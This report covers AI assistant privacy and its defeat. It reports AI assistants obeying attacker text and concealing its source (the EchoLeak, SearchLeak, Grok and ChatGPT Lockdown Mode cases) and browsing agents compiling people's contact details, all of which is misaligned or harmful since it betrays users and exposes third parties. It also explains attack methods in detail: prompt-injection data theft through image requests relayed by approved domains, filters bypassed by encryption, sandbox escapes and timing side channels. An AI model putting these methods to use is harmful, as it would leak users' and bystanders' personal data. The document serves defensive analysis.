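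An attacker can compensate for such an unreliable signal by repeating the question. If a model refuses 40% of the time when the string is correct, and attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one refusal 99.4% of the time. Serpa and colleagues did not reconstruct the whole code. Also, 20 attempts are too few to rule out occasional refusals of harmless lists.

Some refusals quote the data they are meant to protect. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), researchers placed a protected value in the model's input and then tried to make the model include it in its final answer. The value appeared in 52 of 895 trials, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it. An operator can prevent this by running refusals through the output filter or replacing them with a fixed message. A fixed message gives honest users less help in rephrasing their request, and if it appears only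 when the protected value is in the input, it still reveals that the value is there.

Assistants that search documents have a related problem, because operators often tell them to say "I don't know" when the documents do not contain the answer. Someone with a copy of a medical letter about Paul could ask Ruth's assistant about details in the letter. Correct answers would suggest that the employer holds it, and a series of "I don't know" replies would suggest that it does not. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes such a membership inference attack, which needs only a handful of questions and uses refusals as evidence. The attacker must already have the document, so the attack reveals only who holds it.

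Such questions can look ordinary. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an attack whose natural-sounding questions got past the detectors then available. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the search results instead of the wording. A membership question usually matches one document very closely and the rest much less. When the software finds this pattern, it hides the matching document from the model, which then answers without it. The paper reports that the assistant remains useful. But many honest requests in an office are also about one particular letter, so the software might hide the document Ruth needs.

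### Leaks through response times

Identical replies can still leak personal data if they take different amounts of time. *Queuing for Secrets* (2026) describes a remote timing attack as using response times to infer what a server has computed, and from that, sensitive information about other users.

The filter cascades described earlier could create such a difference, since o3 takes about seven seconds longer than Llama Guard to check a message. If the clinic's fast filter passed a message to a slow one only when it named a real patient, a seven-second delay would reveal that the person named was a patient, even if every visitor received the same reply.

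The clearest measurements come from databases. For *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026), Espiritu and Cash built a hospital database with a million patient records, in which each doctor could see only patients at their own clinic. The database software, PostgreSQL, often finds all matching records first and then removes those the doctor isn't allowed to see. A doctor who searches for a patient at another clinic gets an empty result, but it arrives slightly later than if no such patient existed, because the software had to check whether the doctor could see the record.

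Each search therefore answers a yes-or-no question about hidden records, and an attacker can combine the answers. There are a billion possible nine-digit US social security numbers. An attacker can ask whether any hidden number lies in the lower half of that range, then repeat the question within whichever half contains one. About 30 correct answers reveal a complete number. The attacker can then search for combinations, such as this number with a given age or postcode, to put together a full patient record.

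Small errors add up over 30 steps. If each answer is right 99% of the time, the attacker gets a given number right about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). At 99.9%, this rises to 97%. By repeating each measurement up to four times, Espiritu and Cash reached about 99.9% accuracy even when other users kept the server's processors 95% busy. On a lightly used server about 3,000 kilometres away, a single measurement was right 99.8% of the time.

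Accuracy depended heavily on how the database checked permissions. These results are for a rule that looked up the doctor's clinic in another table. With a quicker rule that used a stored setting, one measurement was right only 73% of the time on a quiet server, and eight measurements raised that to 96%. On a busy server, even eight were often little better than guessing.

Espiritu and Cash also found leaks in two widely used text search programs, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. These programs rank results using statistics from the whole collection, including documents the user can't open, so the scores reveal which words the hidden documents contain. An office assistant that searches everyone's files and then removes results the user isn't allowed to see could have the same weakness.

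The safest approach is to apply the permission rule before the search. PostgreSQL can do this, but it often then has to read the entire table for every query, which is slow for a million patients. An operator can also pad response times so that every reply takes as long as the slowest. With the two guard models above, everyone would wait more than seven seconds. A small random delay slows replies less, but an attacker can average it out by repeating the query.

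To save work, a shared AI server may keep its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The second prompt then gets a faster reply, which reveals that someone has already sent the same opening text. *Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared store but delays the reply so that it looks like a fresh calculation. The operator still saves computing power, but the user loses the faster reply. *Mirage* also looks for queries that try many different continuations of the same opening. An attacker has to do this because one query reveals at most a few bits, while ordinary users do not.

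Another option is to keep a separate store for each customer. This removes the leak, but the server then has to repeat calculations it could have reused. *Isonomy* (2026), which also hides timing differences, cites a precedent from cloud computing, where the software that runs virtual machines stopped merging memory between them after timing attacks exposed the shared memory.

Like timing, the size of data packets can leak information. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack on servers where a fast method drafts several tokens at once and the main model accepts some of them. The number accepted affects the size of the packets sent to the user, so someone watching the network could recognise queries with over 90% accuracy.

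### What a filter keeps

A filter's records can expose more than its decisions do, because a log of flagged messages collects the text that the filter judged most sensitive. For example, Prowler found logs with unmasked card numbers.

Redaction with placeholders may create another store of personal data. In the system that Yashwant and colleagues describe, a numbered placeholder replaces each value, so that the model can tell two people apart and the service can restore the real values afterwards. Because redaction happens before the text leaves the service, the model's provider, the application's logs and the debugging records receive only placeholders. But the service needs a table that links the placeholders to the real values, and anyone who obtains both the table and the logs can undo the redaction.

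The operator can encrypt the table and keep the key on a different system from the logs, so that an attacker has to break into both. If each conversation has its own key, a stolen key exposes only that conversation, and deleting a key makes its part of the table permanently unreadable. However, the service must be able to use the keys while it runs, so encryption does not stop an attacker who controls the service. If the operator loses a key, nobody can restore the original text.

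Replacing values with a hash, the output of a scrambling function that is hard to reverse, is not a safe substitute for encryption. A computer that hashes a billion numbers a second can try every ten-digit phone number in ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops anyone without the key from doing this, but the service then can't recover a real value from its hash alone.

The simplest remedy for logs is to record less and delete it sooner. If a filter flags 500 messages a day, a two-year log holds 365,000 of them and a 30-day log holds 15,000. But with only 30 days of records, the operator may be unable to investigate an attack spread over several months. The operator can also leave out the text and record only the type of item, the rule and the time. Reviewers then can't tell whether a block was a mistake, so the filter's errors are harder to find and correct.

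An outside supplier that runs the filter also receives the original text. An operator can avoid this by running the filter on its own computers, but must then maintain and update it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The malicious version of guardrails-ai in May 2026 followed a similar attack in March, when attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. A gateway is software that connects applications to AI services. Because every prompt and reply may pass through it, it is a convenient place for filters and an attractive target.

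According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public Python repository on 24 March. The repository quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The malicious versions searched the computers they ran on for cloud and database passwords, access keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software.

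In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported security researchers' estimate that the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. The malicious code mainly stole credentials rather than conversations, but a stolen database password can give attackers access to the logs and placeholder tables where personal data is stored.

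Mercor, which recruits experts to help produce training data for AI developers, was one company linked to the attack. It confirmed a breach that may have exposed user data, Fortune (2026) reported. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and that the company did not immediately respond to questions about the claim. According to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*, the group was reportedly offering data that included a database of résumés, video interviews and identity documents. These details come from the attackers, so they are weak evidence of what was taken. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

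According to LiteLLM, customers who ran its official packaged version were unaffected because that version used fixed releases of its components and did not automatically install the newest ones. However, fixing versions also delays security updates unless someone checks for them and installs them.

LiteLLM advised anyone who had run the malicious versions to replace every credential on the affected computer. An operator can limit the damage in advance by giving the gateway separate keys for each application, with access only to the data that application needs, so that one stolen key exposes only one application's records. Malicious code can still steal all the keys together if they are on the same computer, so the operator also has to store them separately, and has more keys to track and replace.

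## How is personal data taken out through an assistant that has filters?

The LiteLLM attackers had to get malicious code onto their victims' computers before they could steal anything. An attacker who targets an AI assistant may not need to, because the assistant already has access to its user's mail, files or conversations. If the assistant reads the attacker's text and follows the instructions in it, the assistant finds the personal data and sends it out. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers demonstrated such thefts from Microsoft 365 Copilot, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, despite their filters and other controls.

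### The three conditions

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) attributes data theft through an assistant to a combination of three conditions, the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can send data out.

Ruth's office assistant meets all three. It can open her mailbox, which includes Paul's messages about his operation. Anyone who knows her address can send text to that mailbox. The assistant can also search the web and display images, so it can make her computer or its own server contact a server outside the company.

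The private data can be in a file or in what the user typed earlier in the conversation. A way out is anything that lets the attacker read the data later, such as a link, an image, an outgoing email or the web form in the Superhuman attack. A 2,000-character web address can hold about 300 words, which is more than enough for Paul's name, address and diagnosis.

This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing. An assistant with no private data has nothing to steal, and one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions. If an assistant can't send data out, an attacker may still distort its summary of Ruth's mail, but Paul's details stay inside the company. However, removing any of the conditions makes the assistant less useful to Ruth, who wants it to summarize her mail, some of which comes from strangers, and to search the web for physiotherapists.

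Operators therefore often keep all three conditions and add filters, which make theft less likely but still possible. If a classifier misses 1% of malicious emails and an attacker sends a company's staff 1,000 differently worded ones, about ten will get through. Any of those ten could lead to a theft unless the assistant has no way to send data out.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later used Aim Labs' account in *EchoLeak* to analyse why each of Microsoft's controls had failed.

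The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not an account or any access to the company. The email contained text and no malware, so ordinary mail security was unlikely to stop it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email would cause Copilot to put the most sensitive details it had found into a web address in its answer. Aim Labs called this a "scope violation", because text from outside the company had directed the use of data from inside it. The permission system worked as intended but did not prevent this, because Copilot opened only what the employee was allowed to open.

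Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections in incoming material, but it relied on malicious instructions looking like commands to an AI system. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human reader, so the classifier let it through. The tests of disguised requests showed that guard models in general have this weakness. The email also gave Copilot a reason not to mention it, so the employee would not learn where the odd answer came from.

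The next control removed external links from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which has more than one way to write a link. The control removed links written in the usual way but missed another form. At this point the attacker could steal data, but only if the employee clicked the link.

Using an image meant that the user didn't have to click a link. The notation that the link filter missed also works for images, and Copilot's interface loads an image as soon as it displays the answer. Loading images automatically is safe only if their addresses contain nothing private. Here the address contained the stolen details, so the request for the image would send them out.

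The attack still had to get past Copilot's Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material for a web page. Such a list protects data only if the approved domains don't forward it elsewhere. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, but the domain of Microsoft Teams was, and a service there would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker. Willison describes the service as a redirect, while Reddy and Gujral describe it as a proxy, which would fetch the outside address itself. A proxy is harder to stop with a browser rule because the browser never contacts the outside address.

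Multiple controls add less protection when an attacker can work on them one at a time. Suppose an assistant has three controls, and one attempt in 100 gets past each. An attacker who had to defeat all three at once, without learning which had failed, would need about a million attempts on average. An attacker who subscribes to the same product and works on each control separately would need about 300. After that, the complete attack may work repeatedly until the vendor changes something.

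Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings. These options address the second condition directly, but Copilot may then leave out useful information from a customer or supplier.

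Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking external text with tags and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them. They argue that strictly separating trusted from untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. Tags alone would be a weaker safeguard, since the model may ignore them.

No customer is known to have lost data through EchoLeak. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw outside the research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This is the vendor's own claim, but Microsoft was in a good position to check because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison disagrees because he had already seen the same kind of attack demonstrated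 in a dozen products.

### SearchLeak and Reprompt

A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to take data out through Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time using its search page for company data. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that combined three weaknesses. The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and a single click on it was enough to leak data.

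The link worked because the search page accepted a query in its web address. Copilot treated the query as a prompt and carried out any instructions in it. The design treated any query arriving through the user's browser as the user's own. A filter that examined only emails and documents would have missed the attack, because the attacker's text was in the link. Link scanners were also unlikely to flag it, since it led to Microsoft's own site.

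Varonis had already used this entry point against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes that attack as stealing personal data with a single click. Varonis's researchers were surprised that the entry point also worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have additional safeguards.

Copilot had a control that should have made the answer harmless by converting any HTML, the code that determines how a browser displays a page, into plain text. But Copilot displayed the answer as the language model produced it, a few words at a time, and converted the HTML only when the answer was complete. By then the browser had already found an image in the unfinished answer and requested it, with the stolen data in the image's address.

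A vendor could close this gap by holding back each answer until the check is complete. But if an answer takes 15 seconds to generate, the user would see nothing until then. Varonis instead recommends cleaning the text as it is displayed, so that none of it reaches the browser unchecked.

The final weakness was almost the same as in EchoLeak. Copilot's policy allowed images from Bing, whose image search fetches any address a user supplies. Bing therefore relayed the data to the attacker, as Teams had done a year earlier. In both cases, the policy approved whole domains, including every service Microsoft ran on them. Varonis advises security teams to check each approved domain for services that fetch addresses on request, because closing one relay leaves the others open.

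In Varonis's published example, the attack took the subject line of an email. Subject lines are short but often contain login codes and password reset notices. Varonis warns that the attack could also have reached calendars, meeting notes and company files, including salary information, because Copilot searches with all the victim's permissions.

Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, and Varonis published its report on 15 June, after the patch. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of security flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Aim Security had scored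 EchoLeak at 9.3. Attacks that need a click score lower on CVSS, although many employees would click a link to a Microsoft page.

In August, after the patch, researchers used a similar attack to get Copilot to send out a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

### Grok and the encrypted web page

In the attack on Grok, the user asked it to summarise a web page containing instructions that the page's author had encrypted. The attack needed no email or special link. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by Adversa AI, the security company that found the flaw, explains that a filter could not recognise the instructions because filters classify the text in front of them and do not run programs. The page supplied what was needed for decryption, but a filter would have had to decrypt the instructions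 itself to read them.

Grok used its tool for running code to decrypt the text, then followed the instructions. It collected the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all the prompts in the conversation, and opened a web address containing this data, without requiring confirmation or displaying a warning. In Adversa AI's demonstration, the conversation included a summary of the user's health.

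People have used simpler codes to get past filters for years, but a model can often decode those by itself. With strong encryption, Grok has to run a program to decrypt the attacker's instructions, so they come back as the output of its own tool. Adversa AI argues that the model treats this output as more trustworthy than the same words on a web page. That is plausible, but the report doesn't compare encrypted and unencrypted instructions, so it doesn't show how much the encryption contributed. Adversa AI acknowledges that a weaker code might also have worked.

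The encryption hides the instructions only until the code runs. A filter on the tool's output would have received them in plain text and could have judged them. Adversa AI reports that a security product it sells stopped a similar attack on a coding agent at the tool's output. A filter there could still misjudge cleverly worded instructions, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak.

The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 64%. Even at 20%, if 1,000 people asked Grok to summarise the attacker's page, the attacker would receive data from about 200 of them.

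Adversa AI tried the same method on Google's Gemini and got it to produce forbidden content, but could not steal data this way. Gemini did not meet the third condition because its code tool cannot access outside websites, according to Adversa's explanation quoted in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Gemini's filters had also failed, since the prohibited answer got past them in encrypted form. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the user typed the attack directly in the Gemini test and Gemini differs from Grok in many other ways. Still, the lack of access to outside websites blocked the theft without anyone having to recognise the attack.

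Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or date for a fix, and did not answer messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. Ars Technica published its article the next day and found that Grok was still leaking data. There appears to be no public report of a fix since then. xAI may have changed Grok without announcing it, but users have no good reason to assume so.

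In 2024 the company had closed a researcher's similar reports of data leaks from Grok as "Informational", meaning that it did not treat them as flaws to fix. Willison noted at the time, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, that Grok's built-in instructions began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. An attacker therefore had some personal data to steal even from a user who had connected no files and revealed nothing in the conversation.

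### The gap in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, is meant to stop prompt injections from sending data out. OpenAI launched it for enterprise customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or to outside services. OpenAI acknowledges that prompt injections can still appear in the material ChatGPT reads.

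Willison (2026) welcomed the approach because it uses fixed rules rather than an AI system that an attacker might manipulate. Willison also concluded that if ChatGPT needs Lockdown Mode to withstand a determined attempt to steal data, its default settings do not provide robust protection.

Check Point, a security company, then found a way around the rules. ChatGPT can write the code for a web page and display a preview of it. Because the page may contain programs, ChatGPT runs the preview in a sandbox, an enclosed area that should stop it from reading the application's data or contacting outside servers without the user's consent. ChatGPT blocked the preview from opening new windows directly, but the sandbox's settings still allowed new windows and let them leave the sandbox. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes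 Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, as saying that a window opened indirectly was no longer under the same restrictions.

OpenAI's developers had blocked the usual way of opening a window but left the underlying permission in place. Removing the permission would have blocked the indirect route too. Copilot's link filter had a similar flaw, as it recognised one way of writing a link but missed another, although OpenAI's control was an ordinary software rule that involved no judgement about language.

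An attacker could exploit the gap through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else has customised). In the desktop application, chat data could leak without the user clicking anything. The attacker also controlled what the new window displayed, so they could, for example, show a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the user to install malware. OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode for sensitive work, so people who had turned it on may have shared data they would otherwise have kept out of ChatGPT, and were probably more exposed than they realised.

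OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that Check Point tested and confirmed the fix, and that users had nothing to install. The details became public seven weeks later, on 5 November.

A week before Check Point's disclosure, a company called Parameter Labs showed another serious flaw in the preview. A shared ChatGPT link could run an attacker's code with the victim's login once the victim opened the preview. The attacker could then act as that user, beyond just reading one conversation.

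Check Point had also found an earlier way to get data out of ChatGPT, through the tool that runs code. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes how this supposedly isolated tool could connect to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could use that connection to leak messages and uploaded files. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem itself and closed the connection on 20 February. A rule against outgoing requests protects data only if it covers every feature that can make them, including new ones.

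### The four cases compared

The table sets out who had to act in each case, what the controls missed and what the vendor did.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Grok | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's action | Sends an email | Sends a link to a Microsoft page | Publishes a web page | Supplies a prompt, shared chat or malicious GPT |
| User's action | Asks Copilot about work | Clicks the link | Asks for a summary of the page | Holds a conversation in the desktop app |
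| Filter or control present | Injection classifier, link redaction, approved domains | Conversion of HTML to plain text, approved domains | Text filters | Sandbox, limits on outgoing requests |
| Path left open | Image request relayed by Teams | Early image request relayed by Bing | Tool for opening web pages | New window from the preview |
| Fix | Server-side patch, May 2025 | Server-side patch, June 2026 | None announced; attack worked on 19 August 2026 | Fixed 18 September 2026 |
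| Vendor's response | Issued an advisory, reported no exploitation | Rated the flaw critical | Acknowledged the first report, then stopped replying | Fixed the flaw before the details were public |

In every case except Grok, the vendor had some control on outgoing data, but attackers got around it through a legitimate feature, such as Copilot's loading of images from Bing or OpenAI's previews. An operator that buys an assistant usually can't inspect such features and may not learn when a new one is added.

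A better PII detector would have done little to prevent these thefts. In each case the assistant had legitimate access to the data. Ruth is allowed to read Paul's phone number because he emailed it to her, and a filter that removed it from every answer would make the assistant much less useful to her. But if the assistant puts the same number in the address of an image, the number leaks. A filter that examines only the words cannot tell these two cases apart, because they differ in where the number is sent.

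Redaction can also fail because it isn't applied where the data leaves. Grok put the user's details into a tool call, and some products don't check tool calls. AWS warns that its own PII filter doesn't. A filter on tool calls would need to check the complete address, including any part the attacker asked the model to encode.

### Whether anyone was harmed

All four cases come from researchers' tests of the products, and none has a known victim. Let's Data Science's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* (2026) states that nobody observed exploitation of SearchLeak. Adversa AI describes only its own demonstration against Grok, and it withheld the working attack text because the flaw had not been fixed.

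These thefts are hard to notice, so some may have happened even though no victims are known. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. In SearchLeak, Copilot paused briefly, then gave an answer that might have looked odd. On the company's network, the request would have looked like ordinary traffic going to Microsoft. To find out afterwards whether someone had stolen Paul's details, a customer would have needed the full address of every image that Copilot had loaded.

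Adversa AI advises operators to record each tool call with the actual values the assistant sent, since without them nobody can reconstruct what the assistant read before it acted. For the attack on Grok, such a record would contain the user's name, location and every prompt in the conversation, so the operator would have to protect it as carefully as the conversation itself.

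## How are filters defeated to misuse data about people who are not users?

The thefts from Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT took data from people who were using those products, and a vendor could protect them with a patch. Misuse can also harm people who have never used the assistant. Suppose Paul is one of them, and his football club's website lists him as the contact for new players, with his phone number and the training times. A stranger asks an assistant that can browse the web to find out where Paul spends his evenings. Every page the assistant reads is public, so a filter that checks for leaks of confidential data would not block the answer.

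Paul has no account with the assistant's provider, so he has no privacy setting to change, and nobody tells him when someone asks about him. The assistant can harm him by collecting scattered facts about him into a profile, or by turning an ordinary photo of him into a false or sexual image.

### Collecting contact details with a browsing model

In *PIIGuard*, Liu, Zha and Chen (2026) measured how readily models disclose contact details. They generated 900 web pages, each with a news article and an invented reporter's name, phone number, email address and postal address, and kept 100 of the pages for the final test. They gave each model the code of a page and asked for the reporter's details without disguising the request. GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated every item, and DeepSeek's chat model repeated 98.5%.

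Models refuse more often when a task looks harmful, but their refusal rates differ widely, so someone refused by one model can try another. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, gave browsing agents 550 harmful tasks of eight kinds, 100 of which involved collecting personal details. They reworded the requests to make refusal less likely. In one, the user posed as a wedding planner looking for suppliers. GPT-5.2 finished 37.8% of the tasks, Grok 4.3 finished 92.7% and Gemma 4 finished 99.5%.

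### PIIGuard

PIIGuard is a defence that the owner of a web page can use without help from any AI company. The owner adds a protective prompt injection to the page, hidden from human readers, with instructions for AI models not to repeat the contact details on it.

A program searches for wording that works. It starts with 20 handwritten versions, generates variants, tries them at different places on the page and gives each a score:

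Score = 2a + (1 − b) + 0.25c

Here a is the share of pages that leak nothing, b is the average share of the four items leaked, and c is the share of pages that leak at most one item. Suppose one version leaks all four items on a quarter of the pages and none on the rest, while another leaks one item on every page. Both leak 25% of the items, but the first scores 2.44 and the second 1.00, because the first protects three quarters of the reporters completely.

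A model then tries to reconstruct the details from the replies, so that a reply with a thinly disguised phone number does not count as safe. This check matters because an older defence, disguising characters on the page, protected nothing when GPT-5.4 nano read the page.

Liu and colleagues tested PIIGuard both by giving the model the page's code directly and by putting the page online for the model to fetch with its own browsing tool. The table shows the share of items protected.

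| Place of the hidden text | GPT-5.4 nano, code supplied | GPT-5.4 nano, live page | Claude Haiku 4.5, code supplied | Claude Haiku 4.5, live page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden text | 0% | 5.5% | 0% | 15.5% |
| After the contact details | 98.8% | 51.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Footer | 97.0% | 76.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Metadata | 100% | 6.3% | 99.5% | 12.0% |

The live results are the better guide to real use. On live pages, text in the metadata, the part of a page that describes it to software, almost stopped working, probably because the browsing tools removed it before the model received the page. Text in the footer held up best. The hidden text interfered little with other uses of the page. GPT-5.4 nano's share of correct answers to questions about the live news article fell by at most three percentage points.

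Every page in the test labelled the details, for example as "phone" or "email", so the test did not cover facts written in ordinary sentences, such as a club newsletter's account of Paul's knee operation. Paul also cannot install PIIGuard himself, because the club owns the page.

### When the attacker cleans the page first

A harvester who expects hidden text can have a second model remove it before the main model reads the page. Liu and colleagues tested this with three differently worded cleaning instructions, using versions of PIIGuard that they had tuned to survive cleaning. A notice in the footer protected 86%, 72% or 61.5% of the items, depending on the instruction. Text at the end of the reporter's biography protected 10.5% to 64.8%, and text inside the contact details protected 41% to 43.8%.

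Even the best of these results leaves many people exposed. If 14% of items leak, between 14% and 56% of pages leak at least one of their four items, depending on how the leaks are spread across pages. The harvester can also choose the instruction that works best, or write a fourth that PIIGuard's search didn't cover.

PIIGuard leaves the contact details on the page, since human visitors need them. A simple program that searches the page's code for email addresses will still find them, because it does not follow instructions in the text. PIIGuard therefore protects mainly against people who only ask an ordinary assistant for the details.

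### AutoGuard and harmless visitors

AutoGuard, one of the defences that Lee and colleagues tested, uses hidden text to try to stop the visiting agent altogether by convincing it that its task is illegitimate. The tests ensured that every agent that had not already refused received the text, and AutoGuard immediately stopped 47% of those agents on average. The figure fell to 16% when the operator had told the agent in advance to ignore such messages, which a harvester could easily do.

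AutoGuard also stopped agents from completing harmless tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 such tasks on ordinary pages and 22% on pages with AutoGuard. It completed 0.8% on pages that instead had a manually written command to stop, and 1.6% on pages with a legal notice. Lee and colleagues suggest that sites limit this effect by putting such text only on sensitive pages, such as those for account settings or bulk downloads.

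PIIGuard disrupts harmless visitors less because it instructs the model to leave out only a few details and otherwise continue. But it does so regardless of why someone wants those details, so a reader who asks an assistant how to send the reporter a tip may not get the number either.

### Good and bad injections

Both defences depend on a weakness that AI companies are trying to remove. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), a study of one remedy, describes how text on a website caused Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, to send a user's data to an attacker. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a guard model to find injected text and remove it before the agent reads the page. If Ruth's assistant used such a filter, she could more safely let it read strangers' pages, but the filter might also remove the text that protects the reporter, because it does the same job as the harvester's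 cleaning step.

An assistant can't easily tell which injections are well meant and obey only those. A request to leave out a phone number may protect a reporter, or it may help a dishonest shop hide its complaints line. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of websites, found that injections are already widespread and their aims include both attack and defence. A small set of templates accounts for 95% of them, so a filter that recognised those templates could remove most injections, good and bad.

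Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. When the text was in the footer, the same live pages protected 76.5% of the items from GPT-5.4 nano and 99.5% from the more capable GPT-5.4 mini, which they take as a sign that better models will obey the text more reliably. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. If a developer trains its next model to ignore instructions in web pages, that model could obey the text less reliably.

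Moving the request out of the text the model reads would be more durable. Lee and colleagues suggest an authenticated channel in which a site states its conditions in machine-readable form. The assistant's code could then remove the phone number, and the company could keep ignoring injections. This requires the company's cooperation, which is uncertain. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* notes that browsing agents do not consistently respect the rules sites already publish for automated visitors.

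### Grok's images of real people

Image filters have a different problem, because a request can combine a few harmless words with a photo of someone who knows nothing about it. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that, according to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok made image generation and editing available to all its users in December 2025. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that once the editor was part of the social network X, a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate it on the same platform.

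*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

Grok's developer, formerly xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok. Consent is irrelevant to sexual images of children, so the filter has to recognise the content and estimate the person's age. For adults, the same picture may be acceptable or abusive depending on whether the person agreed to it, and nothing in the picture shows whether they did.

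In January 2026, X announced measures to stop users from editing pictures into explicit images. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* A rule against all explicit edits of real people removes the need to check for consent. It also prevents adults from making such edits of their own photos, but that restriction seems minor compared with the abuse.

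IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June on an investigation that found such images still on Grok after the restrictions. Some of the images may predate the restrictions, so this is weaker evidence about the filter than a test of new requests would be. But when an image was made matters little to the woman in it, and a filter on new requests does not remove old images, so the company also has to find and delete those.

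The company behind Grok and the states disagree about whether users defeated its safeguards or found few to defeat. The company blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and says it promptly tightened its protections. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to the European Union. These points support the states' account, but no court has ruled on it.

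### Where the regulators' cases stand

Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026, and it was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and has not yet decided whether X broke the law. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned to run its own tests of Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation, but Ofcom's October update gives no results.

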